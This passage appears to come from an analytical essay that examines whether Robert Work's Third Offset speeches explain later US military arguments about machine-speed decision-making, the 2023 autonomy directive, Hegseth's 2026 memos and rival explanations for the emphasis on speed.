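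The 2023 directive and the declaration are counterexamples, because neither opens with a case for speed. Conceding that speed is useful also doesn't show that someone learned it from Work. Anyone who warns that speed is dangerous has to assume that it gives a military advantage, because otherwise governments would feel no pressure to use fast machines and there would be little to warn about.

The writers drew different conclusions from that assumption. The commission saw autonomous weapons as beneficial, rejected a ban and looked for ways to limit the danger. Altmann and Sauer also thought that speed mattered, but concluded that governments should slow down. So accepting the premise of speed did not commit anyone to rapid adoption. The difference came from how much each side trusted rivals to keep an agreement, and the commission was openly pessimistic that they would.

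### Who has to prove their case?

The strongest form of the claim would be that people urging restraint had to justify delay, while those who wanted to field a system did not have to justify the risk.

The main evidence against it is the directive itself, which has required developers of some autonomous weapons to seek special approval since 2012. The 2023 revision kept that requirement. According to a second article in Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, while "not actually imposing any major new limitations". The revision probably made approval easier for developers to get, mostly by making the steps clearer.

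Most of the evidence for the claim comes from 2026. In his AI strategy, described earlier, Hegseth treated moving too slowly as the greater risk. In October the department issued a memo on defences against drones that applies this reasoning to individual decisions. The memo, as reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires officials to count delay as an operational risk. An official who turns down a request must explain why in writing to a joint task force. If the official takes no action within 30 days, the person who made the request will notify the secretary's office.

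The announcement does not mention a matching requirement for officials to explain approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a task force spokesperson as saying the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

The memo covers only counter-drone weapons, a defensive use for which the argument from reaction time is strongest. Many of these weapons need a person to fire them, and the memo leaves the rules for using them unchanged. It is good evidence of who now has to justify themselves inside the Pentagon, but weaker evidence about autonomy itself.

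KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes similar evidence from a report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

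Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Hegseth's AI strategy is also a memo, but it sets deadlines.

Outside the Pentagon, people urging restraint have adapted their arguments. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement and makes an "operational, risk-management case" for it. The group argues on grounds of military effectiveness, probably because it has concluded that moral objections won't be enough. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, an early step toward a law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

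Hegseth's orders, which came a decade after Work's speeches, are a more likely cause of the reversed burden of proof than the texts of 2012 to 2016. If those texts had caused the reversal, it should have appeared in the 2023 directive, and it did not.

### Other explanations for the premise

Competition with China would have produced much of the same urgency without Work. The commission justified faster adoption by citing the need to win "the technology competition against a committed competitor". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre disputed that the rivalry was a true arms race but thought it could still lead countries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. Competition is hard to separate from the Third Offset, which was a response to China and Russia. It explains well why officials wanted to adopt AI quickly, but less well why they thought machines should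 make faster decisions, since a country can compete in AI by improving its logistics.

Automated defences, the most convincing rival explanation, better account for why officials accept speed in defence. NSCAI noted that American weapons had used autonomous functions for more than eight decades. Automatic missile defences were in service long before 2014, and the 2012 directive already made an exception for some of them. Anyone working on military policy in 2021 would have known that a person can't always react in time, whether or not they had heard of Work. This explanation doesn't cover planning air campaigns or choosing targets on land, where people usually have more than a few seconds.

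John Boyd's older doctrine of tempo also explains why American officers value speed. Horowitz uses Boyd's idea when he writes that militaries want AI to get "inside the decision loop of an opponent". But Boyd's followers wanted faster decisions from better-trained people, so the doctrine does not explain why officers would seek speed from machines. Work and the board, among others, took the step from people to machines.

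### Citations, careers and resemblances

The clearest documented link between the Third Offset and the later warnings is a citation in Horowitz's 2026 article. Horowitz, a leading critic of speed, credits the phrase "machine speed" to Work, the Third Offset's chief advocate, and cites Work's speech of December 2015. He uses the phrase to explain why militaries want AI. He then argues that the result could be dangerous, a warning he does not credit to Work.

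Work's place on the commission is a different kind of link, because he could argue for his views in its discussions and had a say in the text. But commissioners write such reports together, and the passages about speed can't be traced to one member. Similarly, the 2023 directive can't be attributed to Horowitz alone, since many people worked on the revision and it kept an approach from 2012.

None of the recent sources cited here treats the Third Offset as the origin of current policy. CSIS and the Congressional Research Service date the American approach to autonomous weapons to the 2012 directive. Horowitz cites Work only for a phrase.

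Other similarities may be coincidence. In 2016 Work wanted machines to "buy back the time" for human decisions. Ten years later Horowitz wrote that faster detection could "buy back time" for leaders, but he supported the point with psychology and did not mention Work there. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 gives the same two reasons for autonomy that Work gave in December 2015, the speed of war and the progress of rivals, but a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the doctrine's changes to exercises, war games and an assessment of future threats. The doctrine also goes further than Work did, describing a possible future need for completely autonomous systems in targeting.
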